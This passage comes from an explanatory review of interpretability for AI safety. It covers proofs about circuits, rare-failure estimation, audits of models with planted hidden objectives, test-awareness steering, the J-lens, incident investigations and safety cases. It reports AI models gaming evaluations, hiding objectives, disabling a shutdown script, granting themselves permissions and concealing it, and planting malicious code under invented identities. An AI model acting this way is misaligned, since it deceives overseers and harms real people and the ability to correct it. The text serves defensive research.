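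As with the XOR network, a guarantee doesn't require a unique circuit. In one of Hadad and colleagues' toy examples, a network outputs its second input, $x_2$. One circuit has a single part that computes $x_2$ directly. Another has two parts, which compute $x_1$ and "exactly one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is true", and together these give $x_2$. Both circuits are correct on every input, neither would be if any of its parts were removed, and they share no parts.

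A safety claim would need a second proof about the circuit itself. For example, if the circuit always gives the right class a score of at least 9, and the network's score stays within 2 of the circuit's, the network's score is at least 7. In their main experiments, Hadad and colleagues bounded only the score for the right class, so the network could still give another class a higher score. They also tried stricter measures, including one that bounds every score.

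The choice of region is less clear for a language model. Words can't be changed slightly the way pixels can, and a successful jailbreak may look nothing like the request that the model refused.

### Confidence intervals for causal claims

Statistical certificates are easier to obtain for larger models, because they only require running the model many times. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adds them to patching and swapping experiments, which usually report only an average. The researcher first specifies a distribution $D$ of inputs, a distribution $\Pi$ of interventions, and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The certificate then concerns

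$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D,\; I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,].$$

If the researcher decides on 1,000 tests in advance, a standard inequality puts the true average within about 0.043 of the measured one, with 95% confidence. In practice, researchers often check results as they come in and stop when they like what they see, which gives them many chances to stop on a lucky result. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that all contain the true value at once with 95% probability, so the researcher can stop at any time. A version that accounts for how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than a simpler one.

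The method also lets researchers look for failures without biasing the average. If they try one kind of intervention four times as often as $\Pi$ prescribes, they give each result from that kind a quarter of the weight.

The choice of $\Pi$ can matter more than the number of tests. Asiaee simplified a network for handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, then swapped some of the kept units' activations between images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, the same simplified network agreed only 68.9% of the time. The 99.0% figure is therefore misleading unless it is reported with the 10% swap probability.

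Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. All restored 96–97% of the behaviour on average, and each needed fewer than 120 runs to certify an average of at least 90%. The certificates establish that these averages are high, but they can't establish which circuit, if any, is the mechanism. Asiaee states that the method addresses estimation, not identification.

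The $3/n$ limit applies here too. If a researcher makes 357 swaps and every one agrees with the explanation, the explanation could still fail on about 0.8% of swaps, so a backdoor could go undetected.

### How hard the search is

Most automatic methods for finding circuits rely on shortcuts, such as removing one part at a time. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the circuit-finding problem are NP-hard for multi-layer perceptrons. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve an NP-hard problem in every case.

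One such problem is finding a circuit of limited size that gives the same output as the network on a single known input. This is hard even for shallow networks, and several kinds of approximate solution are just as hard to guarantee.

Finding a circuit that matches the network on *every* input is computationally harder still. Anyone can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but checking it on all inputs may require searching them for a counterexample. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail on other inputs.

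For safety, finding the smallest circuit may not matter much, since a larger one can support the same guarantee. The more worrying result is that finding a "necessary circuit" is also NP-hard. A necessary circuit is a set of neurons that includes at least one from every circuit capable of the behaviour, so removing it would disable them all. A developer would want to find one to remove a dangerous ability that has backup routes.

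Some easier problems can still be solved efficiently, such as finding a circuit and one neuron it needs, although the circuit may also contain many useless neurons. The hardness results are also worst-case results. Programs called SAT solvers often handle large NP-hard problems in practice, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this, but they don't regard their results as a reason to give up.

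### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a well-founded estimate of the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes this approach, which it has described as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability and formal verification. ARC calls such estimates heuristic arguments. They follow the network's structure as a proof would, but treat quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to.

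Suppose a catastrophe requires two conditions, and each holds on one input in 10,000. If they are independent, both hold on one input in 100 million. Supporting such a low rate by direct testing would take 300 million tests without a catastrophe. But each condition would occur about 100 times in a sample of one million inputs, which is enough to estimate both rates fairly well and multiply them.

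The estimate holds only if the two conditions are independent. If a trigger phrase that appears in one input in ten million switches on both conditions, the true rate is about 11 times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that the sample of a million inputs doesn't contain the phrase. Someone would have to find the connection by studying the network.

ARC first tried such methods on small transformers. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two approaches. Importance sampling favors inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for that bias. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values and estimates how often they would reach an extreme. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, the less mechanistic of the two, did best. Jacob Hilton said in an October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*,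 that the team had since moved to simpler networks.

By then ARC had adopted a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as "outperforming random sampling" in understanding what networks output. In its matching sampling principle, ARC conjectures that a method that reasons from a network's structure can estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling can, given suitable information about how the network came to be.

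In May 2026 ARC reached this goal for one kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers MLPs with random weights and random inputs from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The algorithm starts with a summary of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes that summary, without running any inputs through the network. The summary contains the means, the covariances (which measure how values vary together) and, in more detailed versions, terms for how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian.

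In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions of the algorithm were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when there were four. The advantage was especially large for rare events. The algorithm estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error of less than 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, which would usually include no such event.

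This impressive result shows that knowing a network's weights can in principle get past the $3/n$ limit, but it is still far from a safety method. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling at that width. More importantly, the accuracy guarantee is an average over networks with *random* weights, whereas training selects weights for a purpose and an attacker who plants a backdoor selects them to mislead. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that handling either case will require information about how the weights were chosen, such as a record of training. They also list inputs that come from real data, rather than from a formula, as an unsolved case.

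ARC has since started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve the algorithms for random networks. In *Returning to ARC*, the returning executive director plans to spend six months mainly on finding mechanistic explanations and using them to detect misalignment, and expects rapid growth. The post calls this an ambitious bet, which seems right given how far random MLPs are from a trained language model.

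### What AI-written proofs change

AI systems now write long computer-checked proofs in mathematics, sometimes with dozens of agents working together. Using them to write proofs about neural networks could save much labour. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for one tiny architecture, and nobody could do that by hand for every new model. *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides from the Topos Institute, already gave automation as a motive and asked whether people could build a trustworthy pipeline for explaining models if human-level AI arrived tomorrow.

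A small checking program can reject a false formal proof, so a developer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. The developer still has to trust the checker and make sure that the theorem is about the system in use. Gross and colleagues point out that even the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic needs separate treatment.

AI may also make some proofs shorter. Gross and colleagues' doubts concern explanations that a person could understand, but a proof doesn't need to be readable to be valid. An AI could find and use regularities in what looks to people like noise. If there are none, it may have to do the full calculation or accept a loose bound. The complexity results apply to AI as much as to any other method, at least in the worst case. Even a fast prover can't check a language model's prompts one by one, so a guarantee requires a proof that covers enormous numbers of prompts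 at once. It isn't known whether such proofs exist for the models that people use.

A proof also needs an exact definition of the property to be proved. "The output is the largest of the four numbers" has one, but "the output helps someone grow a dangerous pathogen" does not. The same paragraph might be harmless in a textbook and harmful as the missing step in someone's plan. ARC's plan requires a mathematically defined function that scores outputs or states of the world, though the function could be slow and impractical to compute.

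A developer could use a trained classifier to define harmful text. The theorem would then state that the model never produces text the classifier flags, but it wouldn't rule out harmful text the classifier misses. An AI could propose better definitions, but a proof checker can't determine whether a definition captures what people mean by harm.

Some behaviours are easy to define exactly, such as an agent sending a payment without an approval code. But a short program could block such payments, with no need to prove anything about the network.

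## What audits of real models have shown

Nobody can yet prove that a deployed chatbot will never do something harmful, so developers audit their models for signs of danger with whatever tools they have. To measure how often audits work, someone has to know beforehand what is wrong with the model. Researchers can arrange this by planting a fault and asking other people to find it.

### A planted objective and four teams

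Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known exercise of this kind at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the reward models used in training by exploiting their supposed biases. One supposed bias favoured chocolate in recipes, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The model learned about the biases from invented documents, and the researchers also trained it to hide its objective.

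Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the objective. Between them, they used SAEs, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

It is hard to say how much the SAEs contributed, because the winning teams could search the training data as well as look inside the model. The training data contained the invented documents, so a good search could have led a team to the answer without anyone looking at an activation. A single model is also too small a sample to estimate how often such audits succeed.

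The fourth team's failure doesn't show that behavioural methods can't work. Marks and colleagues also introduced user persona sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information when it answers as the assistant may reveal it in another role.

### Fifty-six planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, others from 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess by giving it evasive answers to imitate. For half of the versions, they also penalised confessions.

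An AI agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat normally with the version it was auditing, and it usually had one extra tool. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

| Extra tool | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
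| User persona sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside a chat, and in prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. The helper model wrote many varied prompts for these methods. Without a helper, all three methods did about as well as plain chat.

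None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. The five that do helped mainly on the easiest targets, the versions trained on documents and on evasive answers to imitate. They raised the average success rate on those versions from 40.2% to 46.9%. The rate stayed at about 34% on versions trained on demonstrations. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

This poor result for SAEs applies to only one way of using them. The tool recorded activations at a single layer on 50 general questions and listed the most active latents. If a model's loyalty to a country affects it only when that country comes up, the relevant latent may not activate on any of the 50. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools that produced good evidence when tested alone often didn't help the agent, because it neglected them, couldn't distinguish useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn the evidence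 into a hypothesis. A more capable agent might do better with the same tool outputs.

An extra tool can also make the agent miss something it would otherwise have found. Petri's summaries helped the agent discover excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it noticed a concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits with the summaries, compared with 60 without them.

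The success rate also depended heavily on how the fault got into the model. With text completion and a helper, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of its audits of models trained on documents. The gain from these aids was much smaller for models trained on demonstrations, and it largely disappeared if their training had also penalised confessions.

It is risky to apply any of these figures to natural faults. The planted behaviours came from brief extra training on a narrow set of texts, which may leave unusually clear traces in the activations. A fault from months of ordinary training may leave less distinctive ones. But it could also be easier to find, because its developers haven't trained the model to hide it. AuditBench doesn't show which effect is larger.

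Newer tools may have made methods that look inside the model more likely to succeed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in ordinary English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. On an automated test with a deliberately misaligned model, auditing agents that had these descriptions did better than agents with other tools. They could also succeed without the training data, which removes the main doubt about the 2025 exercise.

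The descriptions can still be wrong, because training rewards them only for making the activation easy to rebuild. If the second model learns to ignore a false claim in a description, nothing in the training removes that claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings by other methods.

### Turning down a model's awareness of tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, is the clearest example of internal evidence changing the verdict on a model that people use. Its rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests. But according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), much of the improvement was an illusion, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them.

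Anthropic's researchers had a direction in the model's activations that represented being in an evaluation. (A common way to find a direction like this is to subtract the average activation on one kind of prompt from the average on another.) They then subtracted it while the model ran:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With its awareness of the test turned down, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases.

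Since the prompts were the same, the intervention caused the change. A clean score on the original tests was therefore not good evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere. Anthropic learned this before releasing the model, and could not have shown it so directly by testing only the model's answers.

But 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. It may be too low, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of the test. It may also be too high, because the direction could overlap with another concept, such as a general tendency to be careful. Subtracting it would then make the model behave worse for a reason unrelated to tests. Subtracting other directions of the same size would show how much misbehaviour comes from the disturbance alone, but wouldn't rule out an overlap with a related concept.

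The method needed only one direction, not a circuit or a list of the model's features, and directions from SAEs did no better. A researcher still had to suspect that the model was recognising tests before looking for the direction.

### Reading concepts with the J-lens

Auditors would prefer a tool that shows which concepts are active in a model even when they have no prior suspicion to test. In July 2026, Anthropic described one, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It takes an activation from the middle of the model and produces a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

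A small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changes the final layer's activations, at that position in the text and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of those rates of change. It differs from prompt to prompt, so the researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\,p,\;i,\;j \ge i}\; \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial h_i} .$$

Here $h_i$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, $z_j$ is the final layer's stream at the same or a later position $j$, and $p$ runs over the prompts.

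The method reads an activation $h$ from layer $\ell$ by first multiplying it by $J_\ell$, a single linear map that replaces all the later layers. It then applies the model's own last steps, which turn a final activation into a score for every token.

The averaging removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose pushing the stream along direction A raises the score for "lightning" by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on three prompts, while direction B raises it by 3 on one prompt, lowers it by 3 on another and does nothing on the third. Direction A averages 0.5, so it contributes to the reading for "lightning", while B averages zero and contributes nothing, even though it changes the score more than A does on two of the three prompts.

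The readings can include things the model doesn't write. In one experiment, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out $3^2 - 2$ without writing out the calculation. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top words changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" at successively later layers, and then to the rest of "crookedly" in the final layers.

**Checking a reading by intervention.** If the J-lens shows "soccer" when the model has silently chosen a sport, exchanging that concept for another should change the answer. The researchers measure how strongly the activation points along the J-lens directions for the two words, say 5 for "soccer" and 1 for "rugby", and swap the two strengths:

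$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{\dagger} h .$$

Here $V$ holds the two directions, $c$ holds their strengths and $\sigma$ swaps those strengths. The swap leaves the part of the activation orthogonal to both directions unchanged. After the swap, the model reported that it had thought of rugby. Across 14 categories, swaps like this brought the new word into the model's top five answers 88% of the time.

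This isn't very surprising, because the J-lens directions are defined by their effect on the model's words. The researchers also ran a harder test of whether other representations of the same concept would work as well. They took the model's activation when someone asks about a concept and split it into a part made from a few J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part made up only 6–7% of the variation. When both parts were scaled to the same size, the J-lens part put the new word in the top five 59% of the time, and the remainder did so 5% of the time. When the researchers also held the relevant J-lens strengths at their normal values throughout the run, the remainder's effect fell to zero. So whatever the model reports about a concept passes through these directions.

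There is evidence that these representations affect a model's behavior as well as its reports. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. It then behaved better in conversations without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the readings of its internal representations. Removing the representations of those words undid most of the improvement.

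In alignment tests, the J-lens picked up words for leverage, manipulation and panic that were missing from the model's answers. It also picked up "fake" and "fictional" when the model treated a situation as a test, and removing those representations sometimes exposed malicious behaviour, as steering had with Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens found "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code.

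Each of these is a lead that an auditor can test by intervention. A reading that shows nothing is much weaker evidence, because the J-lens directions never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and the readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The readings also cover only concepts with a single-token name, although extensions handle some longer ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in a text add enough noise to corrupt the average, and that their improved version of the lens works mostly by discarding those positions.

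Better averaging may not fix a deeper limit of the J-lens, which can miss a property that the model uses but doesn't have to name. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage and asked for the next word, which had to be an adjective, it answered with one, but no word for "adjective" appeared among the top readings. When they asked what part of speech was coming, such a word appeared at three positions in the same passage. The J-lens could likewise miss a harmful habit that works as automatically as grammar.

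The model also has some control over what appears. A concept appeared most often when the researchers told the model to concentrate on it, less often when they told it to ignore it, and least often when they didn't mention it. Anthropic published the paper alongside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One of the commentators repeated some of the findings on an open model, so those findings aren't specific to Anthropic's models.

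### Internal evidence after something has gone wrong

Investigators increasingly use these methods to explain misbehaviour they already know about. In one case from 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview inserted code into a file to give itself a permission it didn't have, then removed the traces and described this as innocent tidying. According to *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article on the news site Transformer, representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time. A tool that translates activations into English described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic said cover-ups like this were extremely rare.

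The transcript already showed that the model had broken a rule. The internal readings help show whether it was confused or hiding something, which matters when deciding what to fix. They are good evidence that the model represented concealment. To show that this representation *caused* the cleanup, the researchers would have to suppress it and see whether the model still removed the traces.

In a more serious case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it.

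AISI's investigators repeated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. If the model's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide to what it believes about its targets, an obvious next step is to examine its activations.

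In Anthropic's simulations of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the rate fell. Better training or a better ability to recognise tests could explain it.

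Anthropic faced the same ambiguity with Sonnet 4.5, and the same kind of experiment could help here. If steering the newer model to be less aware of the test brought the rate back towards 80%, recognition of the test would probably explain much of the fall. If the rate stayed near 30%, that would favour better training as the explanation, unless the steering had failed to remove the awareness.

### How much a clean result is worth

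An investigation that finds nothing is strong evidence only if it was likely to find what was there. For example, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests, and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered that set only while gathering material for METR, an evaluation group that was starting an independent investigation.

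Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is reassuring, but a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in sixteen. The same outside partner also built the tests that produced all four, with the same faulty internet connection, so finding them is weak evidence that the scan would find other kinds of incident.

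The chance of a miss is harder to estimate for audits of a model's internals. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and an audit finds 58% of these behaviours, the rate of the best tool in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the behaviour and the audit misses 42 of them. It clears those 42 along with the 900 harmless models, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 42 in 942, or about 4.5%.

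If the audit finds only 20% of natural faults, it misses 80, and about 8% of the models it clears are dangerous. The developer would see the same clean report in both cases. Planting faults can show how often an audit catches them, but there is no comparable list of the natural faults in a deployed model to check that rate against.

### Why two laboratories changed their aims

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that the field had produced useful partial results but that near-complete understanding still seemed far off. They also wanted to work on problems that would matter soon, because AI was progressing quickly.

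The team now chooses a safety goal and then a *proxy task*, a problem on current models where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. One example is finding an objective that someone else has planted in a model. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations. In hindsight, it had learned little from those scores about whether SAEs were useful, and much more from practical tests such as detecting harmful intent.

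The team also tries the simplest methods first, whether or not they involve looking inside the model. In one study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or shutting down came first. When they added to the instructions that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

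Proxy tasks also have risks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a thought like "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. Critics of the change also argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that their use is rarely clear in advance. The team accepts that this might be true, and its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do. But it thinks the field already does too much of this research because researchers enjoy it.

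Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its new priorities are detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

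One reason Lindsey gives is the recent run of incidents, since investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its situation led it to act. Another reason is that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

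This weakens the case for relying on the methods that take the least effort. DeepMind's researchers could explain Gemini's behaviour because its written reasoning showed that it was confused. If a newer model disabled the script without writing anything about it, researchers could still test it with different instructions, but they would need its activations to see what it had considered.

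## What a safety case would need from interpretability

Audits, tests and monitoring each give a developer part of the information it needs to judge whether to train or release a model. A safety case combines this information into a "defensible" argument for the developer's judgement (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), so that other people can look for its weak points. Companies that build aircraft and nuclear power plants already write safety cases, but the practice is new for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage it and consider using safety cases to check compliance with future regulation.

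### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim about one system in one use. Arguments connect that claim to smaller ones, and evidence supports the smaller ones. Suppose a company wants to run a model as a coding agent on its own servers for six months, and claims that the chance of a catastrophe through scheming is below one in 1,000. It argues that a catastrophe would take three failures:

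1. The model is misaligned and attempts sabotage. The company puts the chance of this at 10%.
2. The monitor misses the attempt. In trials with planted sabotage, it missed 5% of attempts.
3. The sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model, doesn't hold. Testers broke out of it in 10% of their attempts.

Multiplying the three gives 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000, which is within the limit.

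The multiplication assumes that there is only one attempt, but an agent that works for six months could make hundreds. It also assumes that the sandbox is no more likely to fail when the monitor has failed, but a model clever enough to fool the monitor may also be good at breaking out. If the sandbox fails in 80% of the cases where the monitor fails, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.4%, which is four times the limit, even though every measurement was correct.

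The 10% is the weakest number in this case because it is a guess. Behavioural tests could lower it, but a scheming model may pass them on purpose, so this is the estimate for which a developer would most like to examine the model's internals. How much a safety case needs that evidence depends on the type of argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses arguments that a model is completely unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures are strong enough to prevent one, and that a capable model is nevertheless trustworthy. A good enough sandbox could support an argument from control regardless of the model's internal reasoning. An argument from trustworthiness is about what the model would do if it had the chance to cause harm, and it is much harder to make without evidence from the model's internals.

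### Where interpretability enters the guidelines

*Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), Apollo Research's summary of the report by Balesni and colleagues, treated interpretability as something developers might need later. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, expected safety cases to rely at first on monitoring a model's outputs. Developers would also have to show that the model couldn't scheme without leaving readable signs, and that it couldn't do serious harm by scheming. If models learned to scheme illegibly, developers would need to monitor their internals, but Apollo Research judged that no technique for this was robust enough to support a safety case. The newest models can now solve harder problems without writing out the steps, so developers may soon need such a technique.

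Anthropic gave interpretability a larger role in its own 2024 sketches of safety cases, one of which relied on it. But a company can adopt safety cases without committing to interpretability. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes an Anthropic requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. The quoted text doesn't mention interpretability.

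OpenAI published guidelines in September 2026 for reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for doing tasks successfully. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run with a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the technical measures in more detail:

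- **Alignment training.** Developers check the training data, repair tasks that a model can win by cheating, and track whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.
- **Containment.** They secure the sandbox in several layers, attack it continually to find weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, in tests and in internal use.
- **Monitoring.** They run monitors that catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

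This account doesn't mention interpretability. Bu reports that OpenAI wants investigators to use "ablation" to find the root cause of a serious incident, but the experiments concern training, so this presumably means repeating part of the training without some ingredient rather than removing a neuron. The emphasis on known kinds of misbehaviour also leaves a gap, because one of the main reasons for wanting to look inside models was to find dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

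Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence before it continues to develop frontier models. They concern subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine its own alignment and control or that of its successors. None of the four mentions interpretability, but it could help to support each of them:

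| Claim | What interpretability could add |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Signs that the model represents its reward or its grader while it works on a task |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | The same tests with the model's awareness of being tested turned down |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | A search of its activations for concealed intent |
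| Subversive reasoning would be detected | An alarm for reasoning that the model doesn't write down |

The claim about internal use is much easier to check than a universal claim about a model's behaviour, even though it contains the word "never", because it covers a finite number of past conversations. A developer that has kept them all can search every one. If it has also kept the model's weights, it can rerun the model on the saved text and recover the activations, apart from small rounding differences. The search could still miss something, but it doesn't have to account for inputs the model has never received.

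Interpretability matters most for the claim that subversive reasoning would be detected. Apollo Research asks that models' reasoning remain legible, and as long as it is, another model can read it. If it becomes illegible, monitoring activations is one of the few options left. The claim also needs to include a detection rate, because a monitor that detects subversive reasoning half the time supports a much weaker safety case than one that detects it 999 times in 1,000.

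Outside evaluators have started to examine claims like these. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and look at all four areas, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify what developers say about safety. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, thinks this may be premature. She writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims are still too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. She would rather have outsiders produce new evidence, as scientists do, and publish as much of it as they can.

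### Proving a negative

Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to make safeguards highly reliable. In 2025 he argued that, without a major breakthrough, neither interpretability nor behavioural testing was likely to achieve this for AI systems far more capable than people. He suggested a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability.

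Nanda accepts the usual objection to behavioural tests, that a model can recognise a test or pretend to obey, but he complains that people who raise it often don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Superposition and the errors in tools such as SAEs already prevent very confident conclusions, even about a model that isn't trying to hide anything. He also thinks it is implausible in general that anyone could be highly confident about a complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations.

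Proving that something is absent is especially hard. A researcher who finds no deceptive circuit may have missed one, and Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure. Even a small unexplained part can contain enough neurons to affect behavior. In Llama 3.1 8B, 0.1% of the neurons is about 459, and removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B was enough to change its answer to a riddle.

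A commenter on Nanda's post suggested avoiding the problem by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of the model, they could leave out the 0.1% where a deceptive circuit might be, and they wouldn't have to prove anything about that part. The reduced model might still be good enough to do research or supervise other models.

One reply accepted this in principle but doubted that anyone was close to doing it, because the best explanations so far accounted for roughly 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they targeted. Another reply objected to how loosely researchers use the word "understand". An SAE's reconstruction can carry extra information in the exact strengths of its latents, and the latents may not mean quite what their labels suggest. A dangerous mechanism could therefore remain in the 99.9% that researchers wrongly believe they understand.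 Even correct explanations of many small rules of thumb wouldn't reveal what the rules do together.

Running only the part of a model that is understood is still the best answer to the problem of proving a negative, because it replaces an endless search with an engineering problem. At the moment, doing this would greatly reduce the model's performance. The SAE that reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute covered only one layer, and nobody had explained the others.

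Nanda lists several ways to make behavioural testing harder to fool. Developers can have another model read the tested model's written reasoning, edit that reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. A commenter worried that such methods would work less well in practice than in research, because companies train their chatbots heavily to *seem* friendly and the models in the published experiments had less of that training. If so, a commercial model's internals may be a better guide than its answers. Nanda agreed in principle, though he had tried to choose methods that could work despite this training. Another response was that developers should rely mainly on what a model is unable to do, since training it to seem friendly doesn't change that.

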